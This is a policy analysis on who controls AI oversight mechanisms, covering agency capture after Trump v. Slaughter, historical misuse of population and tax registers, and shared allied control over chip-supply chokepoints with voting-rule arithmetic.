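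If agencies are easy to take over, a new government can quickly remove the last one's loyalists, but it can remove honest officials just as quickly. Hungary's constitution gives roughly this power to any party that wins two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which is why Orbán captured so much within three years and Magyar reversed so much within three months. Hungary had to wait sixteen years for the election that made the reversal possible.

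Equal nominations by government and opposition seem the most promising protection against capture, because neither side can fill the agency with its own people, but the members could deadlock. In an AI licensing office, the effect of deadlock would depend on the voting rule. If a developer needs a majority vote to release a model, half the members can block every release. If a model can be released unless a majority objects, half the members can let a friendly company release a dangerous one.

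### Trump v. Slaughter

American law has recently made agencies much easier to take over. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. A 1914 statute let a president dismiss a commissioner early only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

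On June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who can be held responsible for how officials use it only if he can dismiss them. The ruling overturned what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners.

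The old protection had stopped working before then, because the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders over the previous year or so that let Trump dismiss members of three other agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Roberts listed three things the FTC does that count as executive power. It makes rules with the force of law, it investigates companies and decides cases against them itself, and it sues on behalf of the United States. But he left several questions open:

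- **The Federal Reserve.** The central bank may be different because it resembles the national banks of the country's early years, which presidents did not fully control.
- **Specialist courts outside the ordinary judiciary,** such as the Tax Court.
- **Bodies that only gather and report information.** An earlier decision treated such work as help for Congress in making laws, so it may not be executive power at all.

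On the same day, a five-justice majority stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that Trump had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. The ruling also established that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that those reasons must be substantial. *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, suggests that the exception may cover only the Federal Reserve.

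### What this means for an AI regulator

An agency that licensed AI models would make rules, decide applications and probably sue companies that disobeyed. It would have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Under *Slaughter*, then, a president could almost certainly dismiss its head at any time for refusing to block a rival's model. Congress could still set a fixed term, but the president could end it early.

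An institute that only tested models and reported to Congress might keep some protection, which is one reason to consider separating evaluation from enforcement. That protection is uncertain, because Roberts mentioned such bodies only in passing and declined to define the limits of executive power. The opinion also doesn't settle whether ordinary staff, such as the engineers who would run the tests, are protected.

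A commission with seats for both parties wouldn't help much either. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that such requirements lose their force once a president can dismiss the members from the other party. According to Cleary Gottlieb, many agencies that Congress designed this way now operate with one or two commissioners from the same party. Congress could require a quorum that an AI commission couldn't meet without members of both parties. A president who dismissed the opposition's members would then paralyse the commission instead of controlling it. But if companies needed its permission to release a model, paralysis would stop every release, which might suit a president who wanted to bargain with each company separately.

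Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave agencies enormous powers in the belief that presidents wouldn't control them. Presidents now do, and Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known. One of his examples resembles what critics of AI licensing fear. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, threatened "additional work" for the agency if companies did not act over a late-night host's remarks.

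Courts have usually dealt with an unlawful protection against removal by striking it out and leaving the rest of the agency in place. If that continues, an AI regulator would lose its independence but keep all its powers. Congress knows this now, as the legislators who created the FTC did not, so it can decide how much power to give an AI agency on the assumption that the president will control it.

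Roberts defends this result by arguing that voters know whom to blame when a single person is in charge. Hungary gives this argument some support, because a defeated government's appointees kept their offices there after the most decisive election in the country's democratic history. Under *Slaughter*, a new American president could, on the first day in office, replace the people who had abused an AI licensing office. But voters can only blame a president for decisions they hear about, and the rules of the current AI review framework are secret. A company can also lose its market in far less than the four years between presidential elections.

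### How far the comparison holds

No American party could rewrite the Constitution as Fidesz rewrote Hungary's. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states, and neither party has held two-thirds of both houses since the 1960s. Most ordinary laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a president would struggle to abolish or merge an agency by statute, as Orbán did, particularly when the other party controls Congress. Federal judges serve for life, so no government can wait for their terms to end or lower their retirement age.

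US states provide a protection that Hungary lacked, because they run elections and have their own regulators and elected attorneys general, whom a president can't dismiss. If California had an AI safety office, it would keep its staff whoever won the White House. But states don't control exports or the national security agencies, and Congress can override state AI rules, as OpenAI has asked it to do for frontier safety. A governor could also misuse a state licensing office, and most leading developers have their headquarters in one state.

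Hungary and Poland are members of the European Union, which could take them to court and withhold money. No outside body has comparable power over the United States.

Poland is probably a better guide for Americans than Hungary. PiS captured public broadcasting and the constitutional court with a bare parliamentary majority and a friendly president, without amending the constitution. It needed statutes only because Polish law protected the people it wanted to remove. After *Slaughter*, an American president can remove the head of a regulator without a statute.

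A US president could also use PiS's method against the broadcasting regulator from the start. Even if Congress created a well-designed AI commission whose members resisted pressure, the president could leave it alone and have the Commerce Department send export-control letters instead. Commerce already has the legal power, and the president has always been able to dismiss its secretary. An independent AI regulator would therefore protect companies only if Congress also took that power away from Commerce, or required Commerce to get the regulator's agreement before using it against an AI model. Even the second option might fail, because the president could now dismiss any member who refused.

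## What later governments did with registers built for other purposes

A hostile government that takes over a register only has to copy it once, whereas it would have to keep controlling a licensing office's decisions. A compute register is still the mildest control under discussion, because it can't stop a model by itself. Any harm would come from what later officials looked up in it. Governments have often used registers in ways their builders never intended, with results ranging from a disputed deportation policy to genocide.

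### The Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and in 1938 they began keeping a separate card for each resident. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes the head of the national statistics office, who promised that year that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research. The cards also recorded membership of a Jewish congregation.

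Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, and its officials wanted to use the cards to list every Jew. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant in charge of the registers, advised against this. The cards showed religion but not ancestry, and tracing everyone's grandparents would have taken years. In early 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Almost everyone complied, partly because they assumed the authorities could find the same facts in existing records. By August there were 160,820 registrations, according to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*.

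Clerks kept the new list of Jewish residents up to date by putting a tab on each one's card in the old register, where they already recorded every change of address. In 1942 the municipalities sent current addresses to the German office that organized the deportations. Most Jews then received a summons at home, or police came to the door.

About 74% of the Jews in the Netherlands did not survive, compared with 38% in Belgium and 25% in France. Many historians blame the register for much of this difference, but the evidence is mixed. Tammes compared 21 occupied or collaborating countries and regions and found no significant link between registration and the share of Jews killed. Bulgaria registered its Jews, and 18% died. In three of the four places with no registration, the killers murdered at least 90% of the Jews, often with the help of local people who knew who was Jewish.

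Belgium is a closer comparison. The German history website Lernen aus der Geschichte calls registration there far less systematic, but Tammes describes a separate Jewish register that Belgian municipalities kept and updated. Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands* attributes the higher Dutch toll mainly to the German police's sole control of deportations, their use of deception, and the late growth of networks that hid people.

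Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that the register mattered. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate there than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. Tammes also attributes part of the high Dutch toll to registration. The Nazis didn't need a register to commit genocide, but in the Netherlands it probably made Jews easier to find and escape harder.

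### The US census and Japanese Americans

The 1940 US census recorded each person's race, under a law that required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Bureau released the first of several special sets of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many of these residents lived on each city block. It also sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with their removal, which Justice Jackson later objected to in *Korematsu*.

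The maps contained no names, but soldiers who knew which blocks to search did not need names to find the residents. The bureau had arguably kept its promise as worded, but it had helped to do what the promise was meant to prevent.

The Second War Powers Act of 1942 then set aside the promised confidentiality of census records, as a similar law had done in the First World War. Seltzer and Anderson found that even before the bill reached Congress, the Census Bureau's director had been willing to ignore the confidentiality rule so that defence officials could check records on individual Japanese Americans.

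In 2001 the two researchers had no definitive evidence that the bureau had released names, but in 2007 they reported that in August 1943 it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The army would very likely have carried out the removal without census data, though probably more slowly.

### Biometric records in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents and to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers and police who didn't exist. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the portable scanners and took over databases the government had used.

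The best-documented harm came from the old government's ordinary employment records. Human Rights Watch reported later that year that the Taliban had used them to identify people for arrest and execution.

Many Afghans feared that the Taliban would scan people at checkpoints and match them against the biometric databases. There are individual accounts of such scans, but no public evidence of a systematic search. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because a government that hunts people this way has little reason to announce it. The main American military database was in the United States, out of the Taliban's reach, but the portable scanners could also hold records. In 2022 members of a German hackers' association bought a scanner on eBay and found the names, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people still on it.

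### American tax records and immigration enforcement

Immigrants in the United States owe tax whether or not they are there lawfully. Since 1996 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has issued taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number, and for years it assured them that their details would stay confidential. Congress had tightened the secrecy of tax records in 1976, after President Nixon's abuses, but allowed exceptions for some criminal investigations.

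In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use one of those exceptions to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ask the IRS for the addresses of people it was investigating for crimes such as staying after a deportation order. The head of the IRS had refused to act on Nixon's list of opponents in 1972, but in 2025 the acting head resigned and the sharing went ahead. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000 addresses.

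Courts disagreed about whether this was legal. One federal judge refused to block the agreement in May 2025 because its terms allowed only what the law allowed, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly looked instead at what the IRS had done. The law requires an agency to supply a person's address with its request, and ICE had not properly done so in many cases. She suspended the sharing in November 2025 and later found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it had received.

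Judges protected people more in the IRS case than in any of the others. But the first order that stopped the sharing came three months after the IRS had sent the addresses, and a court can't easily confirm that an agency has destroyed every copy.

### What made reuse possible

These cases have several conditions in common:

- The records identified people, or came close enough. A count for a single city block can serve almost as well as a list of names.
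- One office held the records or could collect them quickly. Before the occupation, Dutch records were spread over about 1,050 municipalities, but nearly all of them had reported to Lentz within about three months of the registration order.
- Officials had a way around the original promise. It was a decree in the Netherlands, a statute for the US census and a disputed reading of an exception for the IRS. The Taliban didn't need one.
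- Nobody could delete the records in time.

In March 1943, nine members of the Dutch resistance disguised themselves as police and set off explosives in the Amsterdam population register. They completely destroyed only 15% of the data, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*, and the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers. In April 1944, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the national files and most of the original registration forms burned, but by then the Germans had deported most Dutch Jews.

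A government that wants to delete records may be unable to, because agencies need old ones for audits and investigations. Ending a reporting requirement, as President Trump did for AI developers in 2025, doesn't delete the reports already filed.

In the twentieth-century cases they studied, Seltzer and Anderson found that officials helped repurpose registers less from ideology or fear than from professional zeal and the hope of a bigger role for their office. Lentz and Dedrick were respected experts who saw new uses for systems they were good at running. This weakens the expectation that the engineers behind a compute register would refuse a bad order.

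### Records that people moved or destroyed in time

Danish Jews had better luck with their records. In August 1943, three men stole papers from the office of the lawyer who chaired Copenhagen's Jewish community. On September 8 its leaders moved the remaining records to state archives, and German soldiers who raided the community's offices nine days later found little. The German plan to arrest Denmark's 8,000 Jews then leaked, and resistance groups took about 7,200 of them to Sweden by boat.

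Moving the records probably helped, but so did the leak and the short crossing to Sweden. Destroying a register gains time, which is useful only if the people on it have somewhere to go. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed their lists of Jews when they withdrew, and the city's rabbi refused to give the Germans a new one. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deportations began in March 1944.

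The surest protection is not to collect the dangerous fact. Soon after the war, the Dutch government removed religion from the census and the population register. But officials can't always predict which facts will become dangerous. Seltzer and Anderson point out that persecutors have sometimes targeted people for living in cities or having an advanced education.

### What a compute register would hold

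The table ranks the likely fields of a compute register by how much they would help a government find and punish critics. The order is a judgement and assumes the register covers only large sites.

| Danger | Field | What it would add to what officials could learn anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Customer identity | Who rents the computing power, who owns and runs the customer, and why they want it |
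| 2 | Large training runs | What someone is building, possibly months before release |
| 3 | Owner | Little for big companies; more for a university, charity or newspaper with its own chips |
| 4 | Chip count | How powerful a site is, which is mainly a commercial secret |
| 5 (lowest) | Location | Very little, because large sites are hard to hide |

The comparison with population registers is weak for the bottom three fields. Officials could find a large data centre without a register. Its owner is usually a company with lawyers, and its register entry doesn't record anyone's religion or ancestry.

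The comparison is much stronger if the register covers cloud customers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development uses rented chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A register of owners would therefore mostly list a few well-known companies and reveal little about who was training what. It would need customer records to be useful for safety.

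Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to check each large customer's ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. These records would identify people, including foreign researchers whose right to stay in the country depends on the government, and those identities would be the most dangerous information in a compute register. A customer turned away by one company could split the work among several others, so a regulator would also want to combine the companies' records, which would push the register towards central storage.

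The number of people on the register would probably grow too. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a threshold set at today's largest run will be 1/64 of the largest run in three years. Unless officials keep raising the threshold, the register will gradually include smaller companies, universities and perhaps newsrooms.

Sastry and colleagues see promise in an international chip registry, to which manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer of advanced AI chips. But they warn that governments should first settle whose privacy it might infringe, how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse the information, and whether small users could be exempt. They also worry that a regulator that collected reports on every large training run would attract spies, and that its staff could take valuable secrets to a competitor or another country.

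One reply to the privacy worry is that governments already track border crossings and large cash payments, and that a registry could cover only chips, or quantities of chips, that ordinary people don't buy. This is a good answer for a chip registry, but it doesn't help much with cloud records, because a single researcher can rent many chips without owning any.

Statisticians can protect census data by surveying a sample of the population or deliberately swapping some answers between records, but a compute register with missing or false entries would be useless for finding a dangerous training run. Its designers would have to rely mainly on collecting fewer fields, setting a high threshold and deleting entries early, unless engineers find a way to verify training without storing records.

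### Scattered records can escape oversight

Leaving customer records with the cloud companies would avoid a central list, but it isn't necessarily safe. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They traced each from its original idea to its current use, looking for features that helped officials watch, punish or exclude people. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, and in both fragmented and centralized systems.

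Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a highly centralized facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares. In 2022 police used it to detain 141 people over participation in protests. They detained some of them ahead of a public holiday, before any protest had taken place that day. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement.

Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read car number plates in more than 6,000 cities, is an example of a fragmented system. The police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations that buy the cameras own the data and share it informally, which has let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict access. Police have to give a reason for each search, but many reasons are too vague for an auditor to check. Because no single body is responsible for the whole network, nobody can shut it down with one decision.

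In Amsterdam, by contrast, a single city office ran SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The city cancelled it after tests showed that it was biased and worked less well than the existing process. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled.

The study can't establish whether fragmented systems are more or less dangerous on average. It covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them was available in English, and only one is clearly fragmented. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might prevent it for later work. But the Flock example shows that scattering records doesn't protect people if officials can get them by asking.

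An official who wanted to find out about most large AI customers outside China could start with the records of three cloud companies. The Defense Production Act might allow the president to demand those records, and a company that depends on government contracts might hand them over without a formal order. A hostile president would therefore learn less from a central register than the Dutch comparison suggests, though it would still save time and include customers of smaller providers. Keeping customer names out of the register would offer little protection unless the same law also limited what officials could request from cloud companies and required a record of each request.

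## Sharing chokepoint authority among allied states

One proposed safeguard would require several allied governments to agree before anyone uses an AI chokepoint, for example to cut off a company's chips. A US president can dismiss the head of an American agency but not a Dutch trade minister, and the supply chain for AI chips runs through several democracies. How well those democracies could restrain a president depends on how much of their production is already subject to American law.

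### Who holds what

| Place | What its companies supply | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and have no competitor | New leading-edge factories could not open, and existing ones would slowly lose output without parts and repairs |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's chip-making equipment, older printing machines from Nikon and Canon, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that EUV needs | Factories would run short of chemicals, probably within months |
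| Taiwan | Fabrication of most top-end AI chips, by TSMC | Deliveries of new AI chips would almost cease |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Manufacturers could not finish the chips |
| United States | Nvidia's chip designs, most chip-design software, and several kinds of factory equipment | Designers would lose their main tools, and new factories would lack essential machines |

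None of these places can make a leading AI chip alone. Even ASML's machines depend on German mirrors and on light sources from California. Each place can already stop the production of new chips by withholding what it supplies, but they have no joint procedure for deciding who may buy the chips.

### How networks give states power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which introduced the idea of chokepoints, argues that a few places end up with control because businesses build centralized networks for ordinary commercial reasons. A service that many people already use is more useful to the next person, and large suppliers learn faster and have lower costs. Over time most traffic passes through a few hubs, and customers find it hard to leave unless everyone else leaves too.

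A state with authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operator. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to cooperate.

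SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could use it both to watch payments and to exclude banks, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

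Farrell and Newman add that such institutions can be slow to change because people at home fear that new powers will be used against them. This resembles the loaded-weapon argument, and it suggests that a country's own laws may restrain its use of chokepoints as much as its allies do.

However, the need for allies to agree is a weaker check than it looks. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The European Union objected, but SWIFT still cut off some Iranian banks that November. Although SWIFT was based in Belgium, its member banks relied on access to the American financial system.

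### The foreign direct product rule

The United States has a similar hold over chip-making. Its foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department control foreign goods made with American technology. In 2020 Commerce used a version of the rule to stop the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. The rule applied to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they used American equipment and software.

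The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this to chip-making machines. A foreign machine falls under American jurisdiction in any of these cases:

- It is a direct product of certain American technology or software.
- It comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.
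- It contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.

The US Commerce Department found American tools so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one. Nearly every modern machine contains a chip, so Dutch engineers could design and assemble a machine entirely in the Netherlands and still need US permission to sell it. This requirement applies only to certain equipment going to listed Chinese companies or to countries under an American arms embargo, but the department chooses the equipment and the companies.

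The same rule exempted exports from listed allied countries and from other countries with equivalent controls. In its memo *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the consultancy The Asia Group expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own rules in exchange for these exemptions. Each government still issued its own licences, but knew that Washington could step in if it was too lenient.

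The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would make that threat explicit. It would give Commerce 150 days to persuade allied suppliers to match American controls on chip-making equipment. If they didn't make enough progress, Commerce would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, according to the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists the penalties that ASML or Tokyo Electron could face for continuing to service restricted machines, including fines, loss of American technology and seizure of assets.

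Placing factories in several allied countries therefore doesn't divide authority over the factories among those countries. A president could use the rule to make allies enforce a restriction they had voted against. The rule is less useful for stopping a company inside the United States, but a president has other ways to do that.

### What happened when the Dutch acted alone

Allies also have emergency powers and can misjudge their use. The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. Its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year because he feared that its management would move technology and production to China.

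The legal basis was the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. This supports one premise of the loaded-weapon argument, because the law was first used 73 years after it passed, for a purpose its drafters could hardly have imagined. The minister also belonged to a caretaker government that had lost its majority and was waiting for an election.

A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive at the request of other managers. By then China had banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow some exports after its leader, Xi Jinping, met President Trump at the end of October, and Karremans suspended the order on November 19. The Dutch and Chinese halves of the company were still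 in dispute months later.

The American role is disputed. The day before the Dutch order, Commerce extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed company, a change that would have covered Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

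Requiring allied consent might have helped, because governments with large car industries would have had good reason to ask what China would do next. But it would have slowed an order that Karremans thought urgent. The allies also could not have reopened the factory in Dongguan by voting to do so, because it was in China.

### Unanimous and weighted votes

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint system of export controls called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. They kept common lists of goods that no member should sell to communist countries. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item or to add an item to the list.

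Unanimity therefore kept whatever rule was already in force. One government could block a sale of listed goods that all the others supported, or a new restriction on unlisted goods. An AI agreement would have the same problem. Under Buterin's three-signature scheme, any one body could stop every chip. If stopping them required unanimity instead, a single government could protect a dangerous project.

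CoCom had no founding treaty and relied on its members to enforce its decisions. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba used false papers to sell the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and the other members learned of the sales only years later. CoCom closed in 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still agree on common control lists, but each government decides which exports to allow.

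Intelsat, an international organization set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave larger investors more votes. The American member began with about 61% of the vote. From 1973, a new agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. The board could then pass an important decision if it was supported either by at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the weighted vote, or by all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting weight.

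A member with 40% of the vote could not pass anything alone. It could block a proposal under the weighted rule, since the others had only 60%, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to stop the board from passing the proposal under the other rule.

Researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Intelsat's history suggests that a dominant country will join if it starts with most of the votes, and may later accept fewer. But the United States gave up votes in Intelsat while other countries paid for and used more of the system. If an AI project weighted votes by computing power, the American share might never fall.

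Ansari summarizes several other proposals. One pairs a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. Another, the "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine chip registries and licences with hard limits on how many operations a chip may perform. Ansari mainly criticizes such schemes for relying on mechanisms nobody has yet built to the necessary standard.

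Membership would also be difficult. Most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty. But a treaty without Taiwan would exclude the place that makes most of the chips.

### The arithmetic of joint consent

A *k*-of-*n* rule requires at least *k* out of *n* separate parties to consent, and cryptography could in principle enforce it. Suppose five allied states share a control, and each has a 5% chance of having a hostile government. (This is the illustrative figure used earlier for one presidential term, and is on the high side for democratic breakdown.) If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more are hostile at once is

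10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three hostile states out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Suppose also that each state has a 90% chance of consenting to a justified action. The table compares the possible rules.

| Consents needed | Hostile governments can use the control | Hostile governments can block it | A justified action passes |
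|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | under 0.0001% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 22.6% | 59.0% |

Requiring three of five states to agree looks like an excellent rule. It makes misuse about 43 times less likely than if one government held the control alone, and it almost never blocks a justified action. Requiring unanimity would prevent more misuse but block about two in five justified actions. Giving each state independent control is worse than giving control to one state, because any of the five could then misuse it.

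These results depend heavily on countries backsliding independently, but backsliding spreads between countries. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's PiS party, promised in 2011 that there would one day be "Budapest in Warsaw", and PiS began capturing Polish institutions four years later. Wars and financial crises also strike many countries at once.

One way to model this is with a 10% chance of a bad period, during which each government has a 32% chance of being hostile. The rest of the time, each has a 2% chance. Each state's overall risk is still 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%, but the chance that three or more are hostile rises from 0.12% to about 1.9%, roughly sixteen times as high. Sharing control still helps, but it now cuts the risk by less than a factor of three. If all five governments always turned hostile together, sharing would not help at all.

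The rule is also much less useful against ordinary political abuse, which is far more common than breakdown. If each government had a 30% chance of being willing to abuse the control, three or more would be willing 16% of the time. At 50%, a majority would be willing half the time, so the vote would add no protection.

The governments would also have to agree on a target, so these numbers understate the difficulty of joint abuse. A hostile Japanese government gains little from ruining an American president's critic. It might still agree in return for a favour, such as American help in cutting off one of its own critics.

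Governments may not consent to a justified action independently of one another either. If all five rely on American intelligence about a dangerous model, a single mistake or lie in that intelligence could lead all of them to consent.

### Installed chips, force and pressure

Allies control the supply of new AI chips but have little power over those already in data centres. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, existing chips would keep running. A cut-off would still matter when the industry is growing fast. If the computing power sold doubled every year, each year's sales would exceed those of all earlier years combined, so a government without new chips would soon fall behind. But a president who needed existing models for only a few months, to win an election or crush a protest, could ignore the threat of a cut-off.

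A state can send soldiers to seize data centres on its territory. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Allies could agree to spread new data centres among themselves so that no member could seize most of them, but American companies and their government would have to accept moving a great deal of valuable equipment abroad. If the data centres were not spread out, the allies would need chips that stopped working unless the allies continued to consent to their use.

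Shared authority may also be slow. CoCom could take months over a request, whereas American officials acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak within about a day. A possible compromise would let any member order a 72-hour stop, which would lapse unless three of the five members confirmed it. Under that rule, the June order, which lasted 18 days, would have ended after three unless at least two allies supported it. A hostile government could repeat its orders, so the agreement would also have to limit how often each member could act alone.

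The most serious problem is that a dominant ally can coerce the rest. In the five-state example with independent risks, the chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 1% if the United States can always force one ally of its choice to vote with it. If it can force two, the chance is just over 5%, slightly higher than if the United States held the control alone.

Allies have sometimes resisted American pressure together. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying turbines with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions in November. But European governments had a contract to defend and a clear shared interest. They may be less willing to risk a trade dispute over an American AI company that has angered the president.

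An allied agreement, like an independent US regulator, would restrain a president only if the United States also gave up the powers that let a president act alone.

### How allies reacted to the 2026 shutdown

The June 2026 order against Anthropic made no exception for allies. British politicians complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European Union had been negotiating with Anthropic to get Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. After the order, it had to negotiate with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

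Britain may have asked for an exemption. The Next Web reports that Downing Street did and was told there was "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces that remark to a single unnamed source in the *Telegraph*, and *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the British government denied having asked. No ally is known to have won separate treatment.

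The practical harm was probably small. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and good enough for most purposes, and correctly predicted that access would return. The damage to trust may last longer. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, a technology industry source said foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI, which the administration was trying to sell through a new export programme. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against national security.

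Some customers have alternatives. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't stop anyone from using them. This limits how far a president can misuse AI chokepoints abroad, but also makes it harder for allies to jointly stop a dangerous model.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. AI Frontiers proposed that Europe host data centres for American developers, who are short of computing power and would then have a reason to oppose any move to cut Europe off. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejected this kind of plan in “Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding (2026), arguing that relying on American labs would only deepen Europe's dependence.

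A host government can physically control the chips on its territory, which would give Europe more control than it has now. But an export order could still remove the American models running on those chips, leaving Europe with expensive data centers and no comparable models to run in them.

No allied government appears to have threatened to withhold chip-making machines or memory in response to the June order. In August, the American government drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pax Silica alliance, which the US leads to secure chip supply chains, gives its members no vote on American export controls.

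The MATCH Act has provoked a firmer response because it threatens an ally's industry. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill from passing. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Reuters report that the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it becomes law and will consider countermeasures with the EU. In early December the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

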